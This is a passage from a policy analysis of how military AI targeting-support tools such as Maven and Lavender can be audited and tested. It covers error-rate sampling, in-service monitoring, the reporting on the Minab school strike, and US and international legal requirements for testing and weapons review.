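Suppose a staff approves 2,000 of the fictional tool's nominations over several months. Auditors draw 200 at random and give each file, as it stood when the staff decided, to experts who took no part in the decision. The experts don't know what the staff decided or how the strike turned out. After they have judged the file, the auditors add later evidence, such as new images and damage reports, to determine what the object was.

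Six of the 200 turn out not to have been military. The best estimate of the error rate is therefore 3 percent, or 60 of the 2,000. The exact 95 percent interval runs from about 1.1 to 6.4 percent, or from 22 to 128 wrong nominations. If the assurance case claimed an error rate below 1 percent, the audit is strong evidence against that claim, but it does not rule out a rate below 2 percent.

The precision depends mainly on the sample size, not on the share of nominations sampled. A sample of 200 from 20,000 nominations would give almost the same interval. If the auditors checked 800 cases and found 24 errors, the interval would narrow to between about 1.9 and 4.4 percent.

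Missing evidence can make an audit's error estimate more uncertain than chance does. If the auditors find six errors in a sample of 200 objects but can't establish what another 20 objects were, the tool could be wrong about six to 26 of them, or 3 to 13 percent. Replacing the unresolved cases with easier ones would hide this uncertainty, because the tool may be more likely to get objects wrong in places that nobody can photograph or visit. The auditors also need sources that don't copy the staff's database, because copies would repeat its mistakes.

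The experts' first judgements help separate poor review from poor data, which outcomes alone can't do. Suppose the experts would have rejected four of the six wrong nominations on the original file, along with 11 of the 194 that proved correct. Better review could have caught the four errors, but catching the other two required better data. The staff would also have approved 15 nominations without good grounds. Reviewers who looked only at bad outcomes would miss the 11 that proved correct, although the same habits will eventually produce a wrong strike. They might also blame officers for the two errors that officers could not have detected from the file.

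The experts should judge the file before they learn the result, because people who know that a decision ended badly tend to judge it more harshly. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

### Why rejected nominations need their own sample

An audit of approvals can't show what the staff wrongly turned down, which is the selective-labels problem again. Suppose the staff rejected another 500 nominations. Auditors draw 100 of these, mix them with the approved cases so that the experts can't tell which is which, and find that ten were military after all. Scaling up both samples gives the following estimates:

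| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 1,940 | 50 | 1,990 |
| Not military | 60 | 450 | 510 |
| All | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |

The tool was right in about 80 percent of its nominations, and the reviewers caught about 450 of its 510 errors, or 88 percent. These two samples measure how well the reviewers did in service, which an exercise with planted errors can only estimate. The catch rate is still very uncertain. If there were anywhere from 22 to 128 wrong approvals, it was between about 78 and 95 percent, even before allowing for chance in the sample of rejections.

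Neither sample covers objects the tool never nominated. In the original area of 10,000 objects, the tool left 9,415 unflagged, and ten of those were military. A random sample of 200 unflagged objects would have an 81 percent chance of containing none of the ten. Auditors would need to check about 2,400 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily among objects that scored just below the threshold, as long as they weight the results accordingly.

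### Monitoring in service

A single audit gives the error rate for one period. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that generative models change too often for the Pentagon to test them once and use them indefinitely. A staff could repeat the audit every month.

Some months will show more errors by chance. If the true error rate stays at 3 percent, a sample of 200 will contain 11 or more errors in about 4 percent of months. A staff that raised the alarm at 11 would have nearly a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Fourteen or more errors would occur by chance in about three months in a thousand, so 14 would be a good reason to restrict the tool and investigate. The staff could treat 11 as a reason to draw a second sample.

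When the rate rises, the table helps testers locate the problem. If the tool has become less accurate, they should look for a new model version, a lost data source or a new enemy tactic. If the tool is as accurate as before but reviewers are catching fewer errors, the reviewers may be tired, overloaded or too trusting.

Comparing harm before and after a system arrives gives much weaker evidence. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms reduced harm to civilians. This is a fair challenge to claims that they did, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise in civilian harm reported in the same article, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed too. The number of strikes that Maven aided is still classified, so outsiders can't compare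 those strikes with the rest.

### Damage and near misses

Damage assessment supplies much of the later evidence for an audit. Assessors have to establish what the weapon hit, what the object had been, and whom the strike harmed, which can take very different lengths of time. When missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in February 2026, the American military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Counting the dead took much longer. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists reported tolls of 40 within hours, 149 students by the next day, 168 people later, and 156 from an Iranian prosecutor in April. An audit completed within hours would have recorded only about a quarter of the deaths.

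A military can learn from a near miss without anyone being harmed. A near miss here is a bad recommendation that somebody stops in time, such as the nomination of a building that a lawyer recognises as a clinic. If reviewers catch 88 percent of the tool's errors, there will be more than seven near misses for every wrong approval. Reports of near misses are good for finding kinds of failure but can't give an error rate, because twice as many reports could mean that the tool has got worse or that officers have become more willing to report.

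Reports of concerns are useless if nobody has to answer them. A staff should track how many concerns about current targets are unresolved and how long each has been open. Resolving 40 concerns might take a few analysts a day or two, and the staff could hold back the affected targets until then.

### After-action review

A staff also needs a way to discuss the records. In an after-action review, which the US Army developed for training, participants discuss what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) adapted this method for people who assess AI agents. Reviewers first go over the rules and the agent's objectives. At each decision, they say what they think should happen, watch what the agent does, and examine an explanation of why. They then write down what they learned.

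In two qualitative studies with a strategy game, participants said that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. This evidence is modest, because it doesn't show that the procedure finds more faults than an ordinary discussion, and a game has clearer rules and results than a war. Asking for a judgement before showing the result is still a good idea, for the same reason that auditors hide the outcome from their experts.

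A targeting cell could spend an hour each week reviewing four cases, such as a wrong nomination, a near miss and two chosen at random. Officers would write down what they would have done with the original file, compare that with the system's advice and the actual decision, and then see the outcome. The random cases matter because a review of failures alone will miss bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

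*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes software that could help reviewers by playing synchronised videos from the viewpoints of a person and an AI agent. A language model answers questions using a timestamped log of events. In one example, the person asks why the agent kept chopping wood when they already had enough to build a house. Reviewers can check an answer based on a log more easily than a model's later explanation of its own behaviour, but they should still look up the log entry.

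### The accuracy check on Lavender

Reports about Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza include one of the few public accounts of an accuracy check during a war. Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand and found that the system had identified their affiliation correctly 90 percent of the time. The army then reportedly approved wide use of the system.

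On this account, the check measured whether the intelligence staff agreed that a marked person belonged to an armed group. It could not show whether the army should attack that person, how many relatives were at home, how many militants the system had missed, or whether officers would notice the one in ten people marked by mistake. The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Confirming this would not catch a man marked by mistake.

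If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly marked, the 95 percent interval for the error rate would be about 7 to 14 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 of the 37,000. These are not estimates of wrongful deaths, because marking a person did not necessarily mean attacking them. The error rate could also have changed later. One source said that when the army defined militants more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A new sample after each change of definition would have measured the effect.

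The Israeli army denies the central claim, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Whether Lavender was a database or a recommender matters less than whether officers treated a person being marked in it as sufficient reason to attack. The army could answer much of the criticism by releasing an audit that shows how long analysts spent on each person it attacked and which sources they opened.

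### The Minab school strike

The Minab strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. With Maven's help, the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. Kane and Chaudhry put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

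Most press accounts begin with an old record. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the error. In a letter to the defence secretary that July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the site's status as early as 2019, but that the military had kept revalidating it as a target.

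The accounts differ more about the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the record. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The target-development platform itself displayed such alerts. If these accounts are right, the software may have given the right warning and people overrode it.

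Later reports describe a larger role for AI. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed to the strike, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

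These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because of the old record, and officers could have approved it without heeding the alerts. The accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame the software or another office.

The pace of the first day seems a weak explanation by itself. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Kaine's letter says the initial strikes used preselected lists, so the staff probably had more than a day to check them. Checking the targets against public maps might also have helped. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to do this automatically and flag anomalies for people to review.

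Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), but this is hard to assess without the logs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His uncertainty is plausible because a supplier does not necessarily see how a customer uses its model on a classified network.

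The campaign also used language models other than Claude. In June the government said in a court case that xAI's models had helped enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). Investigators therefore can't assume that any language model that contributed to the Minab nomination was Claude.

The Pentagon has released very little. Egypt Independent reported that investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April and that an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base, according to Airwars. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections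 were on 3 November, and O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November.

Five kinds of record would settle most of the dispute about AI:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| History of the site's database entry, including the 2019 concern | Whether people had made the school a target before any AI processed it |
| Maven's log of the nomination, with its inputs, score and rank | Whether the software proposed the site, moved it up the list or only displayed it |
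| Versions of every model in use | Whether Claude, another language model or a vision model contributed |
| Alerts shown, and who dismissed them, when and on whose orders | Whether the software warned the staff and people overrode it |
| Time each reviewer spent, and the images and files each opened | Whether human approval involved a real check |

With these records, investigators could also recreate the target list with and without Maven's ranking. If the school stood 300th with the ranking and 1,600th without it, the ranking probably put it among the first day's 1,000 targets. If it stood near the top both times, the ranking made little difference, but investigators would still need the reviewers' records to find out whether the reviewers had checked less carefully because they relied on the system.

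## What do American rules require?

American rules require tests of weapons, of equipment that the armed forces buy and, from 2027, of AI models. None of the main public rules clearly requires anyone to test whether an AI system's advice is good, and officials can waive some of the required tests.

The force of a rule depends largely on who can set it aside. A federal statute binds the Department of Defense until Congress changes it, and officials can waive it only where the statute allows. A presidential memorandum binds the executive branch, but the president can replace it at any time. The department's directives, instructions and manuals bind its staff, but the secretary of defence can rewrite them or let others waive them. Guidebooks only give advice.

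### Directive 3000.09 and advisory systems

The best-known rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before fielding.

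At the second review, these officials check that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that trained operators can readily understand its controls. They also check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that someone will watch for changes in its data, surroundings and use. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

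Similar checks would be useful for Maven, but it is hard to see how the directive could require them. It applies only to weapon systems, and software that only advises a staff doesn't fire anything. If lawyers treated the software as part of a weapon, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. Its definition of these weapons expressly includes pointing out potential targets to operators and prioritising them, provided an operator still decides which to engage.

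The classification still matters because the directive would require rigorous developmental and operational testing, auditable data sources, trained operators and a legal review if the fictional tool were part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but not if it were separate software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The testing requirements would then apply, but senior review would not, unless the department also narrowed the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

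The exemption depends on whether an operator makes the decision, regardless of how well. Reviewers who accept wrong nominations almost as often as right ones still formally select every target.

The directive's idea of failure also fits weapons better than advice. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", mainly the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose a staff approves a strike on a former barracks that is now housing, and the bomb hits that building. The staff did intend to hit it, so the engagement was arguably an intended one, even though the nomination was wrong. (Lawyers could dispute this, because the definition also covers unacceptable collateral damage.)

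The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The department now has to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). But an advisory system doesn't need the senior review, so there is no waiver to report to Congress.

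On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The department does not appear to have published a new text since, so the public version is still the one from January 2023. Even an on-time update might have left out advisory systems, because the memorandum doesn't call for the department to add them.

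### The general rules on operational testing

Advisory software is still subject to some testing rules. Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), applies to everything the department buys through its formal acquisition system, including software, so it should apply to Maven as a programme of record. Testers have to use trained operators, realistic threats and the other systems that the software will work with. Tests must also represent the use of information to support "human and automated decision making". This allows testers to examine the software's advice, but the instruction doesn't define good advice.

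Under the instruction, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief independent tester, decides which programmes go on an oversight list, then monitors their tests and reports on them independently. Programmes that aren't on the list still need operational testing, but they get less outside scrutiny.

Federal law sets some of the requirements. It bars a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational tests. This is a strong safeguard for aircraft, because the Air Force can't buy the whole fleet before testing a few. It is poorly suited to software, because another copy costs almost nothing and a planning tool can reach thousands of users without anyone deciding to start full production.

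### Section 1533: models, systems and advice

Congress came closer to covering advisory systems in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law that took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1533 orders the department to create a cross-functional team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

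| Deadline | What the department has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on AI in particular areas of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

It is unclear whether the department met the first deadline. The law requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each milestone, but not to tell the public. The same act required a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of the end of June, no public material showed whether the committee existed.

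It is also uncertain whether the framework will cover recommendations. It has to include performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles, nearly all for "artificial intelligence models". The section never mentions recommendations, and its only mention of users concerns their number. The department could satisfy the section's wording by requiring the fictional tool to find 90 of 100 military objects with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, without checking whether a staff makes better decisions with it.

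But other parts of section 1533 allow the team to require more. The team has to set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk" and create a process for approving each use. It could therefore require more evidence from a model that drafts courses of action than from the same model when it summarises emails, and that evidence could include trials comparing a staff's work with and without the model's advice. The department also has to apply the framework to whole systems, not just models. The section therefore permits tests of a model's advice but doesn't require them. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress left important terms such as "governance structures" undefined, which will make it harder for Congress to judge the team's progress.

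The law does not name the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as a member of the team, although the secretary can add other offices. The omission seems odd because the director's office has the most experience judging whether equipment helps the people who use it.

Only "major" systems have to go through the assessment. A major system must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm. It must also have at least 500 users a year within the department and support military operations, training, planning or the department's other functions. The definition excludes systems used only for research, development or testing.

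Maven, with over 100,000 users, easily meets the 500-user threshold. A specialised targeting tool might not, because it would take 25 cells the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's, with about 20 people each, to reach 500 users. Software can fall below the threshold because it lets a few people do the work of thousands, while a personnel system with 600 users could count as major without affecting any strikes. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few users. The number of recommendations a system makes, and the harm they could do, would be a better guide to how much testing it needs.

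The timetable is another weakness. An assessment in January 2028 would come two years after the law took effect, and by then the system could contain a different model from the one it has now. The framework must specify time periods for validating models, so the team could require regular retesting, but Congress did not set an interval.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), other sections of the act require the department to write a security policy for all its AI, covering data poisoning and unauthorised access. They also require intelligence agencies to develop testing standards that cover efficacy, appropriateness and lawfulness, among other qualities. Testing for appropriateness comes closer to judging advice than anything section 1533 requires of the armed forces.

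Congress enforces another of the act's demands by limiting spending on the department's main command-and-control initiative until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Section 1533 has no such penalty, so a missed deadline would lead mainly to difficult questions at a briefing.

### The January 2026 strategy and its waiver board

While the team works on its framework, the department is under orders to field AI faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) on 9 January 2026. The strategy requires the CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding.

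The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board to remove these blockers, which meets monthly under the department's under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. According to Air University's official account, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

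The strategy doesn't list the rules that the board may waive, but its wording suggests roughly the following:

| Requirement | Source | Who could set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Complete operational tests before full production of a major weapon | Federal statute | Congress, but not the board |
| Assess major AI systems by January 2028 | Section 1533 | Congress, but not the board |
| Update Directive 3000.09 and write standard test methods | Presidential memorandum | The president |
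| Hold a senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, with notice to Congress; possibly the board |
| Run operational tests of other software with trained users | Instruction 5000.98 | Probably the board |
| Keep a set of test data that developers never see | Manual 5000.101 | Probably the board |

The last two rows contain most of the tests that would reveal bad advice. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress. The defence committees must be told within a month when the senior review for an armed drone is waived, but apparently need not be told if the board waives realistic user trials for a tool that nominates thousands of targets. None of this shows how often the board has granted waivers, or whether it has waived any test of a targeting system.

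The strategy also changes what programmes have reason to measure. Its flagship projects, including Agent Network, have to report how quickly they deploy AI. The CDAO has to track the use of AI systems and their effect on missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those two measures. A good measure of mission impact could show whether advice improves decisions. But usage is much easier to count, and a planning tool can be popular because it is fast and persuasive. If officials rely mostly on usage, they will count a popular tool as a success even if it makes errors that nobody notices.

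The strategy also orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. A company that had tested its model only for summarising reports would then have no contractual way to stop the department from using it to rank targets. The department would have to set the operating envelope itself, and the board can probably waive the tests needed to find that envelope.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

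National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 also calls for faster adoption, but it covers assurance in more detail. It requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also asks for a plan for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

It requires the secretary of defence, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days. That deadline fell on 3 October 2026. Two White House officials review the methods before they are published "where appropriate", so the public may never see all of them.

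Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision seems aimed mainly at suppliers that might cut off a system, but it would also keep test evidence valid for longer and help testers, who need to know when a model has changed to decide whether to repeat a trial.

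The White House defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A tool that meets its required detection rate is reliable in this sense, even if it recommends striking a radar that the staff could have jammed. The memorandum doesn't limit the test methods to particular kinds of AI, so they could cover advice, but it doesn't require them to.

The memorandum's section on accountability covers only censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and it makes commanders responsible for meeting its obligations in those areas. It doesn't address who is responsible when a bad AI recommendation leads to civilian deaths abroad, although the memorandum's introduction says AI can help minimise such harm.

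The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. It ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, so the old guidance lapsed before its replacement was due. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so the family of someone killed in a strike couldn't sue on the ground that an agency had ignored it.

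### Who is left to carry out the rules

Even strict testing rules achieve little without people to apply them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He argued in his memorandum that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require. The armed services' own test agencies still run most operational tests, so the cut did not halve the amount of testing. But the director's staff check those agencies' plans and report independently on the results, and a smaller staff can examine fewer programmes closely.

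Congress later protected one part of the testing workforce. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the secretary must send Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing. These teams can find ways to break into a targeting database, but they are less likely to notice that an AI tool recommends the wrong target when nobody has attacked it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the department's responsible-AI work on 14 October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the department counted 378 uses of AI in February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO division responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts that month. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022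 responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

A council that is supposed to settle disputes about responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept it from meeting. Working on that guidance was a reasonable use of a small staff's time, given that Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, but the lapse in meetings shows how little spare capacity the division had.

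These figures don't measure how well anyone tested a particular system, because the division writes guidance and coordinates, while programmes and the services do the testing. The unfinished tasks may also vary greatly in importance. But the shortage directly affects the rules, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the same 2022 plan, and the CDAO now also has to lead the section 1533 team. The CDAO therefore has to speed up deployment, help remove obstacles to it and write the standards that might slow it down.

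GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with its staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The department can decline GAO's recommendations, but it would have to follow a law based on them.

The CDAO keeps the same duties under its new name. Vincent reports that the change follows a presidential order of September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, and that existing AI regulations still apply. The office's redesigned website now names only its head and principal deputy, so it is harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for assessing a system.

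### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress could close some of these gaps in the next defence authorisation act. By July 2026 both the House and the Senate had drafts. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes them as partly an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Basumallik and colleagues report that negotiations were under way that month, so the final text may differ from both drafts.

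The House draft would require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, within a year of the bill becoming law. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility for force that involves autonomous or "artificial intelligence-enabled systems", and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and can stop each use of force. Depending on how the department reads the reference to AI-enabled systems, the policy could also cover tools that only give advice. Those procedures would help investigators identify whose decision to examine after a wrong strike, but naming the responsible commander doesn't establish whether the advice was good or whether the commander had time to check it.

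The Senate draft sets out a policy for autonomous weapons in much more detail, with minimum standards for the department. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether that process would survive. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the drafts also address reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. Incident reports could be valuable for advisory systems if they covered bad recommendations that somebody stopped in time, as well as breakdowns and cyberattacks.

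Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider writing all or part of Directive 3000.09 into law, possibly for only a year or two at first so that the law doesn't become outdated. That would put those rules outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. But if Congress copied the directive's definitions along with its safeguards, the law would exclude advisory systems, as the directive does.

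## What do international law and other states require?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every strike, whether an officer or software first proposed the target. Three of its rules matter most for military advice. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions in attack require commanders to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

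All three appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and they also bind states that have not joined the treaty, as customary law. None of them mentions software. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the people who use a system, not the system, must comply with the law.

### What the rules ask of a commander who relies on advice

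Under the rule of distinction, a commander can treat the fictional tool's score as evidence but must personally decide that the building is a barracks. The law sets no minimum percentage. Protocol I also requires an attacker to presume that a house or school is not in military use if there is doubt. That presumption only helps if someone has a doubt, and nothing on the screen would have prompted one, because both of the staff's sources listed the 50 former barracks as military.

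Proportionality requires commanders to judge both civilian harm and military advantage. A tool may be able to estimate how many people are inside the blast radius, but the value of destroying a radar depends on what the commander plans to do next. Testers can at least compare the tool's harm estimates with later counts of civilian deaths. If a tool predicts an average of two civilian deaths per strike and the later counts average five, commanders who trusted it have probably approved some attacks they would otherwise have judged excessive.

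Under the rules on precautions in attack, commanders must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, as far as is feasible. If several targets would give a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A system that ranks weapons by time, distance and fuel could leave out the option safest for civilians, and the commander would still have a legal duty to look for it.

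According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, legal writing on precautions and decision support has concentrated on operators, especially their biases and lack of time. But the people who set the tool's threshold and choose the records it reads determine much of what an operator can verify. If nobody has tested for out-of-date entries, an officer with five minutes can't make up for the missing test.

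*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Minab school strike was a potential war crime. An outdated record wouldn't by itself prove that the strike was a war crime, because an attacker can make an honest and reasonable mistake without breaking the law. The warnings that officials reportedly ignored seem more important, since they suggest that checking the site again was feasible.

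### Does advisory software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies before any attack, and Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that it is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

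Some of the states that drafted the protocol wanted an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons, and the article doesn't require it to publish the results. The duty binds the parties to the protocol, which include Britain, China and Russia but not the United States or Israel. The United States carries out reviews anyway, but Israel does not, according to the legal journal *JUSTICE*.

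Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only gives advice. *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems* calls the position unclear because the protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method".

The first argument against weapons review is that advisory software injures nobody until a person acts on it. Maps and weather forecasts also affect attacks, and nobody submits them for review. A "method of warfare" usually means a way of fighting, such as a siege, rather than a planning tool. And whether an attack is lawful depends on the target and the circumstances, which a reviewer can't know years in advance.

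The case for review relies on the article's purpose. The drafters included means and methods as well as weapons, so they evidently wanted states to examine more than the weapons themselves. A 2022 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog argues that a military's choice of other technologies may affect what it can do as much as its choice of weapons, and that states should review "technologies of warfare". The ICRC's submission treats AI that influences how forces use weapons as part of the method of warfare.

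A map doesn't propose whom to attack, so the comparison with maps is a weaker objection than it seems. Reviewers could ask whether a change in the software's output would change what the staff strikes, or with which weapon. It would for the fictional tool and for Maven's weapon rankings, but not for payroll software. Reviewers also already deal with unknown circumstances. Because a soldier can use a rifle unlawfully, reviewers ask about its normal or expected use.

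This makes a fairly strong case for reviewing tools that nominate targets, but the law isn't settled, and the ICRC's wording varies. The main text of its submission says states "should" review AI that affects the use of weapons. Its annex says they "must" if the software is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For other software that advises on force or detention, it asks states to consider a review, at least as good practice.

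A state that rejects the wider reading still has to take precautions. If its commanders rely on an untested tool to approve strikes, they will find it hard to argue that they did everything feasible to verify the targets. The wider reading mainly changes when faults are found, since a review could expose them before anyone is at risk.

### What a review would have to test

A reviewer would have to assess each use of the fictional tool separately. Only 15 percent of its flags are correct, so a staff that struck every flagged object would mostly be attacking civilian objects. Using the same flags to decide where to send a drone for a closer look would not raise that problem. The reviewer would probably prohibit the first use, approve the second, and ask for evidence that officers obey the prohibition when they are busy.

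That evidence has to cover people as well as software. According to the ICRC's annex, reviews must take account of automation bias and other user tendencies, and states must update a review when they put a system to a new use or modify it in a way that alters its function or effects. On this view, states would have to update the review if replacing Claude with other language models in Maven changed the advice, even though the screen looked the same.

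*Designing Lawful Military AI*, a Perry World House paper, argues that Article 36 reviews aren't enough on their own and that militaries should build legal checks into the whole life of a system and each step of targeting. This approach suits software that changes every month better than a single review before purchase does.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC doesn't oppose AI decision support. Its submission says such tools may help commanders comply with the law, for example by tracking where civilians are or recognising a protective emblem. The submission's annex contains 16 preliminary recommendations, which are not binding except where they restate existing law.

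The ICRC asks developers to test systems against simulated enemy deception and civilian behavior and reactions, and to examine whether a system affects its users' ability to follow the law. It says developers should retest when the intended use changes, when a modification alters the system's effects, or when reviews of real use show disappointing results. They should also record the limits of their tests and tell users about them, including when all testing was done in simulation. Few published test results for military AI include such a warning, although an officer could use one immediately.

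The recommendations on use are stricter. Armed forces should use a system only for tasks and settings for which they have rigorously tested and reviewed it, and never in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officers must not base a legal assessment on the system's output alone, and must check that output against other reasonably available information. This check adds little if the other source copies the same database, as in the example of the former barracks.

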